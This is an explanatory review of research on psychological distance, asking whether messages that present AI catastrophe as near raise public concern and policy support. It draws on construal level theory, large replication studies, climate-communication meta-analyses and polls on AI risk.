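# Does presenting AI catastrophe as near in time, place and person raise concern?

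## What does it mean to present a risk as near?

Psychological distance is how far away something feels from oneself, here and now. Climate communicators borrowed the idea from psychology because it seemed to explain why people who accept that the planet is warming do so little about it: the harm falls later, elsewhere and on others. Some people who warn about advanced AI now similarly suspect that the public would worry more about AI catastrophe, and do more about it, if it felt close. AI catastrophe means harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction.

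A proximizing message is one written to make a risk feel nearer. The two invented messages below are about the same catastrophe, with the words that differ in italics.

> *Later this century*, an advanced AI system *might conceivably* escape human control and shut down *power grids around the world*. *Much of humanity* would not survive the collapse.

> *Within three years*, an advanced AI system *will probably* escape human control and shut down *the power grid in your town*. *You and your family* would not survive the collapse.

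| What changes | Distant message | Near message |
|---|---|---|
| Time | later this century | within three years |
| Place | power grids around the world | the power grid in your town |
| Social closeness | much of humanity | you and your family |
| Likelihood | might conceivably | will probably |

These four dimensions come from construal level theory, which is built on the idea that people picture things more abstractly the further those things are from direct experience (Trope and Liberman, 2010, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*). *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2021) describes the dimensions as when something happens, where, to whom, and whether it is likely to happen at all. Researchers call the last one hypothetical distance.

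A writer can change the place or people in a description of a risk more freely than the date or likelihood. A worldwide collapse of power grids would include the grid in your town, and "much of humanity" may well include you, so changing the place or the people just describes a different part of the same event. Changing the date or the likelihood changes the forecast, so a writer can't honestly replace "later this century" with "within three years" just to get a stronger reaction.

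Trippers along one dimension do not always move along the others.

A risk can feel close in time but remote in place. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Lee and Barnett in which British schoolchildren placed today's climate impacts farther away on the map than future ones. The review also cites Katz, Shealy and Godwin, who found that American engineering students expected to be the last to suffer.

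### Stated distance and felt distance

The table lists stated distance, which is given in the text. Felt distance is how near or far the risk seems to the reader, so researchers have to ask about it, usually with a rating scale from something like "feels very close" to "feels very distant". Van Boven, Kane and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling Close*, complain that many earlier psychology studies conflated the two. Researchers varied the weeks until an exam or the months until a camping trip and assumed that felt distance changed to match.

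Presentation can make a risk feel nearer without changing its date or location. In three experiments that Keller and colleagues review, students marked the current year on a timeline. Some timelines ran far into the future (to 2085, for example) and others were short, so the same future year sat closer to the present on the long ones. That year felt nearer to students who got a long timeline. Other researchers asked Americans to scroll across a computer map from home to the Maldives. The islands felt closer when the map was zoomed out.

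Describing a risk as near can also fail to make it feel near. Keller and colleagues count 23 climate experiments that presented impacts as near or distant and then checked whether this changed how distant they felt. Thirteen shifted every dimension of distance they targeted, and seven shifted some. Jones, Hine and Marks, for instance, showed 333 Australians videos that presented climate change as near or distant on all four dimensions. The videos changed how distant it felt on three dimensions, but not clearly on time.

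*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes the arrival of superhuman AI within a few years, may be an example of this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who want to mobilize the public on AI risk, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the scenario "feels" unrealistic to most people, who therefore dismiss it easily. They did not measure this reaction. If they are right, the early date brings the event closer in time without making it feel more likely, and may even make it feel less likely.

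### From nearness to action

Advocates expect a proximizing message to work through a chain:

stated nearness → felt nearness → concern → policy support → behaviour

Concern is how worried a person says they are. Policy support is stated agreement with a specific measure, such as a regulation, a tax or a limit on development. Behaviour is what people do, such as donating or writing to a legislator, although many of the climate experiments measure only what people say they intend to do.

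Even when people feel that a risk is near, they may not become more concerned, support costly policies or act. Keller and colleagues' review includes two surveys on climate change that show this. Gubler, Brügger and Eyer surveyed 587 Swiss pupils and found that concern was related to how likely and socially close climate change felt, but not to how close it felt in place. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid surveyed more than 9,000 Germans and Americans and found that people who saw climate change as close in time gave more support to climate policy in general, but no more to costly measures aimed at meat and fossil-fuel cars. In *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, Maiella, La Malva and colleagues (2020) reviewed 19 studies and found exceptions to the link between felt nearness and action. Some people regarded climate change as real and tangible but did not act, and others acted although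 it felt distant.

Opinion on AI has similar gaps. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters put AI among their two top issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs attribute this to distance, arguing that the danger stays theoretical while voters see no impact in their own lives. That is plausible, but the results would be the same if voters thought that nothing could be done, or if some of them chose "likely" without much conviction.

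People can also support a policy without being concerned about the risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 25% are not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. Those figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of Americans belong to both groups and must support the standards for some reason other than fear for human survival.

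The effect of a message shrinks along the chain even if every link holds. In an invented example, a message raises felt nearness by 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average), and each later link passes on three tenths of the effect that reaches it. Concern then rises by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations, policy support by 0.036 and behaviour by about 0.01. A real message may also reach policy support by some other route, but the example shows how a message can clearly raise felt nearness and have no detectable effect on behaviour.

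### How researchers test the chain

Researchers mainly use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents different texts to read. People who seek out alarming articles about AI already differ from people who avoid them, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age and prior worry. Researchers can then attribute later differences in their answers to the texts.

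Many of the climate experiments compared a near message only with a distant one, with no control group that read something unrelated or nothing. If the near group ends up more concerned, the near message may have raised concern or the distant message may have lowered it. Without a control group, we can't tell which.

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether a message changed what it was meant to change, in this case how distant the risk feels. Its wording deserves more attention than it usually gets. Keller and colleagues note that some researchers asked how distant climate change in general felt, while others asked how distant the date in the message felt. For AI, these two questions could get very different answers, because a reader may feel that 2029 is close but that an AI catastrophe in 2029 is a remote prospect.

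An effect size gives the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, so that results from different scales become comparable. Researchers write it *d*, or *g* with a correction for small samples, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. Van Boven and colleagues' first experiment makes a good worked example. They asked 40 students to recall an embarrassing moment and assigned them at random to describe it either emotionally or neutrally. The students then rated how distant the moment felt on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.90 after an emotional description and 6.66 after a neutral one, and the standard deviation across the two groups was about 2.08. So

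*d* = (6.66 − 4.90) / 2.08 ≈ 0.85

which is large. But 40 people are few, and a confidence interval shows how much that matters. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeats of the experiment. With 20 students in each group, it runs here from roughly 0.2 to 1.5, from a small effect to an enormous one. An experiment of that size that found an effect of 0.2 could not even rule out zero. With 1,000 people in each group the margin narrows to about 0.09 either way. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting the 0.036 in the invented chain above, researchers would need some 24,000 people.

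In that experiment, the students who wrote with feeling came to see the event as nearer. Van Boven and colleagues found the same pattern with dentist visits and a national tragedy. Emotion can therefore make an event feel nearer, whereas advocates of proximizing messages assume that nearness produces emotion. The events studied were mostly from people's own lives, and the pattern may not hold for a risk like AI catastrophe. Still, when a survey finds that people who feel a risk is near also worry about it more, the worry may have made the risk feel near.

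A third factor may also explain both felt nearness and action. Wang and colleagues point out that felt distance from climate change is closely correlated with doubt that it exists, and may simply be a way of expressing that doubt. The usual survey questions on hypothetical distance also ask how sure people are that climate change is happening, so sceptics score as distant by definition. This is why Wang and colleagues warn against treating felt distance as a "lever" based only on a correlation, even though surveys often find that people who feel climate change is nearer do more about it.

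Random assignment can establish that a message increased both how near the risk felt and how concerned people were, but not that the nearness caused the concern. A message that presents a risk as near is often also more frightening, and the fright may have caused the concern instead.

### Why compare AI with climate change?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why the public does not respond to warnings of extinction by AI. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Only the last is straightforwardly about distance. If anything, avoidance of death might make people respond less when the risk is presented as near, because "you and your family would not survive" is a much blunter reminder than "much of humanity".

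Some evidence suggests that people worry less about remote dangers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents worried much more about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about future catastrophe, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). But present problems are also better documented and easier to believe in, so distance may not be the reason.

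Advanced AI may not feel distant in time either. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, 49% expected AI at the level of human experts within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Swedes were more doubtful. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 of them, and only 28.4% expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Many Americans, then, already see the technology as near, but the catastrophe, and the thought that it would happen to them, may still feel far off.

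Climate change is the closest well-studied comparison to AI catastrophe. Both endanger whole populations, are hard for any one person to see or stop, and depend on governments for remedies. Keller and colleagues found 84 studies of the psychological distance of climate change, 51 of them experiments. Three differences limit how far their findings apply to AI.

A message about AI catastrophe can't show a past example, as a climate message can with last year's flood. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with nuclear war, which has not happened on a large scale either. They argue that the 1983 film *The Day After* moved viewers who knew the pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered bombed cities themselves. Most people's only images of an AI takeover come from *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, and they know those images are fictional.

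The date is also in dispute. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, cites a study by Walsh in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2061 and the median non-expert by 2039. Both estimates predate today's systems, but they show how much a date can depend on who is asked. Experts disagree even more about how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A reader who does not want to believe a claim such as "within three years" can therefore find a prominent researcher who also rejects it.

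Finally, AI catastrophe has no obvious location. In another experiment that Keller and colleagues review, Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel showed residents of the San Francisco Bay Area a map of the sea rising over their own region. Nobody can draw such a map for a loss of control over AI. A writer who wants a local message has to tie the catastrophe to something in a particular place, as the invented message does with the town's power grid, and readers may then worry about the grid instead of AI.

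## Does the theory of psychological distance predict more concern?

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, does not by itself predict that nearness raises concern. Its main prediction is about what people consider when they make up their minds, and it leaves open how worried they become. Those who recommend presenting threats as near have added that step themselves.

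### From distance to abstraction

Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person pictures something. According to the theory, distance makes the picture more abstract. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you are likely to think of well-dressed people and of celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

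*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) explains why distance should make people think more abstractly. Details change from one time or place to another, so people thinking about a distant event do better to focus on the gist. For example, the request "play a CD" makes sense only where people own CDs, while "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere.

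How people picture an event then affects how they judge it. People who picture it abstractly give more weight to its purpose and desirability, while those who picture it concretely give more weight to practical matters such as feasibility. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Todorov, Goren and Trope asked people how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns, some especially desirable and others especially feasible. When a campaign was unlikely to take place, people were more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing to sign up for the feasible ones. So distance changed which campaigns appealed to people, without making them keener on campaigns in general.

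For the two invented messages about AI and the power grid, the theory predicts that a reader who expects the grid in their own town to fail within three years will think about water, candles and whether engineers could restart the grid by hand. A reader who pictures grids failing around the world later this century would think about what humanity stands to lose, or whether anyone should build an AI that could cause this. Either reader could end up more worried, because the practical details might make the danger vivid or make the story sound far-fetched.

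Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) show in *Climate Change From a Distance* that researchers can easily derive opposite predictions from the theory. A concrete picture of climate change might make it feel close and people readier to deal with it, but an abstract one might strengthen their self-control and so lead them to favour long-term policy. To predict more concern, researchers also need an assumption about which considerations will make people worry.

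### Fear and scepticism

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered*, assumed that fear is a concrete reaction to the immediate situation and that scepticism about climate change is an abstract belief. They tested the resulting prediction that people with a near focus rely more on their fear when they judge the risk, and people with a distant focus rely more on their scepticism.

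In one experiment, 80 psychology students at a British university read about climate change. The near text mentioned the UK three times, and the distant text had phrases like "all over the world" in the same places. On average, students were about equally willing to act after either text. Support for policies to cut emissions was 3.58 out of 5 with the near text and 3.54 with the distant one, and intentions to cut one's own emissions averaged 3.43 with both.

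The two groups did seem to base their judgements on different things. The table gives slopes from both of the team's experiments. A slope of 0.34 means a person whose fear is one standard deviation higher judges the risk to be 0.34 standard deviations higher.

| Experiment | Link | Near text | Distant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | fear and judged risk | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| First (80 students) | scepticism and judged risk | 0.10 | −0.58 |
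| Second (330 UK residents) | fear and judged risk | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Second (330 UK residents) | fear and intention to act | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Slopes like these could explain how a near message affects individuals without changing the average. Going by the first row alone, a student whose fear is one standard deviation above average would judge the risk 0.34 above average after the near text and 0.11 below average after the distant text, a difference of 0.45. For a student whose fear is one standard deviation below average, judged risk would be 0.45 lower after the near text than after the distant one, so the two effects cancel out. If the same held for AI, a near message would worry people who were already frightened and reassure people who were not.

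The evidence for this pattern is patchy, though. It appeared in four of the first experiment's ten tests (fear and scepticism, on five outcomes each). It did not appear in what students intended to do themselves, where the sceptical ones intended to do less whichever text they had read. In support for emissions policies, it appeared partly because frightened readers of the distant text were *less* supportive than calm ones, which nobody had predicted. Brügger and colleagues also found no sign that the texts had changed how abstractly students thought. They asked students to sort 30 effects of climate change into groups, expecting abstract thinkers to use fewer, broader groups, but both sets of students used a little over four on average.

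In the second experiment, the researchers tried to induce fear. Each participant read a near or distant text and watched either a frightening or a calm video. The frightening video had dramatic music, a car swept away by a flood and warming of "up to 6.5°C". The calm one showed a parked car in water and gave a figure of 2.4°C. People who saw the frightening video reported more fear, but they did not rely on that fear more after the near text than after the distant one. The video by itself also did not change judged risk, policy support or intentions.

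The pattern reappeared only when the researchers used people's own ratings of their fear in place of the video, and then only for judged risk and intentions. Those ratings were not randomly assigned, so, as Brügger and colleagues acknowledge, people may have been more afraid because they already thought the risk was high. The evidence for the half of the pattern that concerns scepticism comes only from the 80 students.

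One result does favour proximizing messages. In the second experiment, people who read the near text thought climate change was more likely to harm them and their area than the other group did (an average of 3.49 against 3.31, *d* of about 0.25). But the near text described the effects of climate change in the UK, so its readers may simply have learned about harm there. Support for policy was almost the same in both groups (3.37 against 3.36).

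### Measuring distance and abstraction together

Wang and colleagues measured both felt distance and construal level, which earlier climate researchers had rarely done. They surveyed two groups of just over 200 Australians each. To measure construal level, they used the Behavior Identification Form, in which people choose between a concrete and an abstract description of an everyday action, such as "planting seeds" or "getting fresh vegetables" for "growing a garden". They also asked people to estimate ranges, such as the most and least water anyone uses in a shower if the average is 62 litres, and counted a wide range as a sign of abstract thinking.

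In the first survey, people who felt closer to climate change were more willing to give up time, money and effort for the environment, even after the researchers allowed for politics, scepticism and other factors. In the second survey the correlation was weaker, and it was no longer reliable once they allowed for those factors.

Construal level was a worse predictor. In the first survey, people who gave wide ranges on environmental questions chose costlier cuts in emissions. In the second survey they did not, but people who chose abstract descriptions of environmental actions were more willing to make personal sacrifices. The two measures of abstraction were unrelated in both surveys, so they are unlikely to measure the same thing.

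The surveys also did not show the theory's central link between abstract thinking and greater psychological distance. In the first survey, abstract thinkers felt no more distant from climate change than concrete thinkers, and in the second, those who chose abstract descriptions felt closer to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a flaw in the questions may explain the reversal. People who care about the environment might choose the abstract description of carpooling, "reducing the number of cars on the road", because they support that aim.

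The team then ran an experiment with 319 students in Perth in 2015. Most watched an animated map of rainfall declining across Western Australia over 70 years. The researchers changed only the dates and the accompanying message, so that the drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. They then asked either *how* rainfall was changing, to prompt concrete thinking, or *why*, to prompt abstract thinking. Neither the dates nor the questions changed how distant climate change felt.

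Each student also received ten one-dollar coins and could give any of them to a charity that restores the local landscape. They gave about $6 on average, and neither the dates nor the questions made a reliable difference. Students who felt closer to climate change gave somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22), although the researchers had failed to make students feel closer to it. The experiment was an imperfect test of an early date, because students who saw the drought arrive in 2014 may have compared it with the weather outside and concluded that it was not so bad.

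### Does distance make people think abstractly at all?

Wang and colleagues concluded that the theory might not hold for climate change, although it seemed well supported elsewhere. Much of that support came from a meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues, who pooled 125 studies of whether distance makes people think more abstractly. They found a roughly medium average effect (*g* = 0.475). Independent laboratories found effects as large as those found by researchers who had worked with Trope and Liberman.

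Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. Soderberg and colleagues looked for gaps where small studies with weak results should have been, and estimated that 39 were missing. Adding estimated results for those studies lowered the average effect to 0.299. They did not treat this figure as better than the original, because the method can correct too much when studies differ a lot, and because imprecise measures would have lowered the original estimate.

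Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with newer methods of correcting for publication bias. The corrected effect was close to zero, according to Calderon and colleagues. The typical study had 70 participants, and Maier's team also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced. Even if the true effect were 0.475, a study comparing two groups of 35 would detect it only about half the time. A much higher success rate suggests that failures went unpublished or that researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

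Most new experiments have had similar results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory (2025)*, a conference presentation, covers repeats of 20 randomly chosen published studies, with 6,513 participants in all. Nineteen of the repeats failed to replicate the original result. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, or a *d* below about 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues ran the largest test, which a psychology journal published in final form in 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories recruited 11,775 people, mostly students, in 27 countries and regions. Everyone filled in the Behavior Identification Form, choosing, for instance, whether to describe "locking a door" as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The researchers varied one kind of distance for each person. A positive effect in the table means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory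 predicts.

| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original *d* | New *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | you do these things tomorrow | you do them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | your new home is just outside your city | it is just outside a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social closeness | a person much like you does them | a person with little in common with you does them | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
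| Likelihood | you help a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | the friend has a 5% chance of moving | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

The original experiment on time had 32 participants, and the one on place had 68. The team found no suitable study to repeat for social closeness or likelihood, so they adapted the same task. Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. On average, people who imagined next year gave abstract descriptions of 9.41 out of 19 actions, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow.

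The result for social closeness contradicted the theory, but this was because of the form's wording. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones. For example, the abstract description of greeting someone is "showing friendliness", and the concrete one is "saying hello". People chose the nicer descriptions for the person who resembled them. When the researchers accounted for this, the effect fell to 0.006.

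The form seems able to detect differences in abstract thinking. When the lead researchers directly asked people in an earlier test to think abstractly or concretely, scores on the form differed by 1.42 standard deviations. People also rated the distant versions as farther away than the near ones, by between 0.98 and 1.98 standard deviations. But the form misses some kinds of abstraction, such as sorting things into broader categories, and the theory's predictions might be more accurate for those.

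### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory replied in the same journal in 2026, in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive, some did not answer in their native language, and some translations lost the original meaning. They also call the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant the descriptions sounded, and argue that the manipulation checks did not test the manipulations used.

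Inattention could have masked an effect, since 17.4% of participants could not correctly recall the distance they had been asked to imagine. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, although its confidence interval now just included zero. They also found no evidence that the effects differed by country or language. If poor translations had hidden a medium-sized effect in some laboratories, it should have shown up in the others.

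The objection to the manipulation checks is stronger. Each participant rated a distance from an experiment they had not taken part in, and the question about time was only how near "tomorrow" or "next year" feels. The answers show that people know next year is farther off than tomorrow, but not that people kept next year in mind while they chose descriptions of 19 household tasks and other activities.

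The defenders also reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and found an effect of time in both. An earlier paper by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), supports them. The researchers had 485 students spend a minute imagining their lives either a day or a year ahead. Those who imagined the year ahead chose more abstract descriptions (*d* = 0.276, confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46). The researchers excluded anyone who got the date wrong, so inattention can't have diluted the result. But they also list an unpublished experiment by Bar-Anan, with 897 people, that found a small effect in the opposite direction, and they think the 2015 meta-analysis, which Ledgerwood co-wrote, probably overestimated the effect.

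The two sides' results on time may be compatible. The confidence intervals from Sánchez's and Calderon's teams overlap between 0.10 and 0.16, so a small real effect would fit both. The case for place, social closeness and likelihood looks much weaker, because the defenders' new evidence concerns time. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, recommends revising the theory as evidence comes in instead of declaring it a success or a failure. That seems sensible, but if the theory were revised so that only time mattered, and only slightly, it would no longer include the idea that all four kinds of distance work alike.

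### What would remain for risk messages

If the theory is wrong, or right only about a small effect of time, abstract thinking can't explain much of a near message's effect on concern. Suppose distance changes abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction changes concern by 0.3, which is a generous assumption. The effect on concern would then be 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024. An experimenter who finds a clear rise in concern after a near message should look for another cause.

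Some practical advice would lose its basis too. Brügger and colleagues suggest pairing near messages with concrete information and distant messages with abstract information, arguing that people find matching messages easier to take in and more persuasive. This advice assumes that people think concretely about near things and abstractly about distant ones. Researchers would also have less reason to generalize from one kind of distance to another. For example, they could infer little from an experiment on flooding in participants' own region about how an early date affects concern about AI catastrophe.

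Experiments that directly compare near and distant messages would still be useful, because their results do not depend on the theory. People also have ordinary reasons to worry more about a near danger. If they become convinced that a catastrophe is likely, or that it will come while their children are alive, they have more to worry about, however abstractly they picture it.

On this simpler account, the four kinds of distance would affect concern differently. A higher likelihood should raise concern most directly. Moving the scene to the reader's town should add little, because a worldwide catastrophe would already affect that town. An early date should matter only to readers who believe it.

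## What do reviews and meta-analyses of climate messages find?

People who feel that climate change is near tend to do more about it, but messages written to make it feel near hardly change how much people do. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) report both findings in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, which includes one meta-analysis of surveys and another of experiments. They preregistered both, recording their plans beforehand, which left them less freedom to pick the method that gave the most striking result.

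| | Surveys | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 40 | 34 |
| People | 36,305 | 57,855 |
| Average correlation with climate action (*r*) | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| Size of the effect as *d* | 0.49 | 0.06 |

The surveys measured how distant people felt from climate change, so the negative figure means that people who felt farther from it did less. The positive figure in the experiments means that people did slightly more after a message designed to reduce distance. "Action" here includes what people say they intend to do.

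The last row uses a standard conversion, *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²). For the surveys this gives 0.48 / 0.97 ≈ 0.49, the difference between people who feel one standard deviation nearer than average and people who feel one standard deviation farther away. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who felt nearer would be more active about 64 times in 100. For the experiments, the same comparison between people who got the near message and people who did not gives about 52 in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

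If all 57,855 people had been in one experiment, the margin of error on the correlation of 0.03 would be plus or minus about 0.01. The uncertainty is larger than that because results varied between experiments more than expected by chance. Messages that tried to reduce several kinds of distance at once had larger effects than messages that targeted one. The year of the study, its risk of bias and vulnerability to climate change did not explain the differences between experiments.

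Langlais and colleagues also estimate that, under the best conditions, messages could change personal intentions by more than *r* = 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2. They had not planned that analysis, and conditions that researchers pick out after seeing the results tend to look better than they are. But their checks for publication bias supported both main results, which is reassuring because similar checks removed most of the published effect in research on construal level theory.

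### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Weak messages could explain the whole gap between 0.49 and 0.06. The larger figure compares people two standard deviations apart in how distant climate change feels to them, and a short text or video is unlikely to move anyone that far. If nearness causes action as strongly as the survey correlation of 0.24 suggests, a message that made climate change feel closer by a quarter of a standard deviation would raise action by 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 standard deviations, which is what the experiments found. If the typical message made it feel closer by half a standard deviation, the predicted effect would be 0.12, twice what was found, so only half of the correlation could be causal.

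A lot depends on how much the messages reduced felt distance, and Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *"Going the distance"?*, note that experiments often fail to reduce it substantially. Real events may have a larger effect. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and the psychologist Ben Newell, in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), attributes the rise largely to the bushfires of 2019–20. But he doubts that describing the change as a reduction in psychological distance helps explain it. A season of fires also brings fear, smoke and months of news, any of which could raise concern.

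The survey correlation may also arise because acting on climate change makes it seem nearer. Someone who has paid for solar panels has a reason to think of climate change as a problem here and now. Kris De Meyer, who studies neuroscience and geography at King's College London, told Grist, a climate news site, that people usually act first and then adjust their beliefs to justify the action. If he is right, surveys would show a link between nearness and action even if messages that present climate change as near had no effect.

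Alternatively, something else may affect both how distant climate change feels and how much people do about it. If, to use invented figures, people's politics had a correlation of 0.5 with distance and −0.5 with action, those two links alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 between distance and action. That is almost exactly the figure from the surveys, and it would arise even if distance had no effect. This is a realistic worry because in one of the Australian surveys by Wang and colleagues, the link between distance and action was no longer reliable once they allowed for politics and scepticism.

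In the 2026 results, the survey correlation was stronger for cutting emissions than for preparing for the effects of climate change, which fits a shared cause better than an effect of nearness. If nearness itself motivated people, it should matter at least as much for preparation, which protects their own homes and fields. Similarly, in a survey of Californian farmers that Maiella and colleagues review, Haden and colleagues expected worries about local water and heat to lead farmers to adapt, and beliefs about the global climate to lead them to cut emissions. Cutting emissions is more politically divisive than preparation, so politics could produce the pattern that Langlais and colleagues found.

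Research on hope has the same problem. In *Hopium or empowering hope?*, Geiger, Dwyer and Swim found that more hopeful people engage more with climate change (*r* = 0.18), but experiments designed to make people hopeful were inconclusive.

### Does climate change feel distant in the first place?

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) examined 27 opinion polls from around the world in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. Advocates of near messages assume instead that the public sees it as remote.

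*Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that in twelve of the polls, a consistent majority thought climate change had already reached their country and local area or would do so within a few years. In one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents felt its impact in their everyday lives. As early as 1997, 48% of respondents in a Gallup poll cited by Grist thought climate change was already happening.

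But the answers depend heavily on the question. In a British poll that Reynolds describes, only 21% felt that climate change had already affected them significantly. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% saw it as a risk to their country within 20 years, but people can see a danger to their country as a danger to others rather than to themselves.

Studies in which people speak or write freely suggest that someone can sincerely tell a pollster that climate change is happening in their country and still picture it as distant. Keller and colleagues describe one study in which participants wrote ten statements about climate change and another in which children put questions to experts. Many participants in both seemed to feel very distant from climate change. When Leviston and colleagues had groups sort and rank pictures, people linked climate change most strongly with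 distant, abstract images, although local ones stirred more emotion. Some residents of a flood-prone area deliberately kept climate change at a distance because its consequences were overwhelming.

Even so, the polls undermine the usual claim that distance holds most people back. They also limit what we can learn about AI from the experiments. If most people already think climate change is close, a message has little room to make it seem closer (a ceiling effect). The same kind of message might have more effect when it is about a catastrophe that few people think has begun.

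Van Valkengoed thinks researchers helped to spread the mistaken belief by misreading a British survey from 2011. More than half of its respondents expected to see the effects of climate change where they lived, but later papers often cited it as evidence of the opposite. The belief then spread to practical guides, and only 6% of those that recommended talking about local impacts mentioned that solid evidence for doing so was lacking.

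### Counting results and pooling them

Van Valkengoed and colleagues also examined 30 experiments on whether making climate change seem closer increases climate action, which included support for policies, donations and low-carbon habits such as driving less. Twenty-five did not show an increase, according to Lab Manager's *Most People Feel 'Psychologically Close' to Climate Change*.

This count, in which five in six experiments failed, can overstate how often the messages fail. An experiment usually counts as a success only if its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Small experiments often miss that threshold even when the message works.

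Suppose a message raises action by exactly 0.2 standard deviations in each of 30 experiments, which all have two groups of 100 people. Each experiment has only about a 29% chance of a significant result, so we would expect nine significant results and 21 non-significant ones. Counting these results would wrongly suggest that the message usually fails. Pooling the data from all 6,000 people would give an estimated effect of 0.2, give or take 0.05, which would support the correct conclusion that the message works a little every time.

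The count can also mislead in the other direction. If no message had any effect, about one of 30 experiments would still produce a significant result in the hoped-for direction by chance. Five did, so some of the messages may have worked, although testing several outcomes in one experiment makes a chance result more likely.

Pooling also has a weakness, because the average may not describe any actual message. A video of a local flood and a map with altered dates both count as reducing distance, and if one works and the other does not, the average falls between their effects. Here the two methods reach similar conclusions, because an average effect of 0.06 is so small that most experiments should fail to detect it, as most of the 30 did.

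### Effects on attitudes

The 2026 meta-analysis and the count of 30 experiments cover only action, not worry. The best source on attitudes is *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021). It pooled 76 American experiments, with 76,033 participants, that tested climate messages of every kind. It included only experiments with a control group that received no climate message.

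Across all 76 experiments the average effect was just 0.03, but some of the messages were misinformation, which researchers had included in order to study how to correct it. Without the sceptical and mixed messages, 69 samples remained, with an average effect of *g* = 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.10). The effect differed by type of attitude:

| Attitude | *g* | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 0.12 | 33 |
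| Climate change is a risk | 0.11 | 17 |
| Humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 30 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 | 17 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.01 | 34 |

Policy support barely changed, and the difference from the other attitudes was statistically reliable. Rode and colleagues suggest that this is because people think about what a policy would cost them, and because many of the messages were written to change beliefs rather than to win support for a law. The result also fits the idea that effects get smaller at each step from concern to policy support, but the rows come from partly different experiments, so they do not show how any one message affected each step. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which compared 11 messages in 63 countries, similarly found that reducing distance increased belief the most, but another message increased policy support the most.

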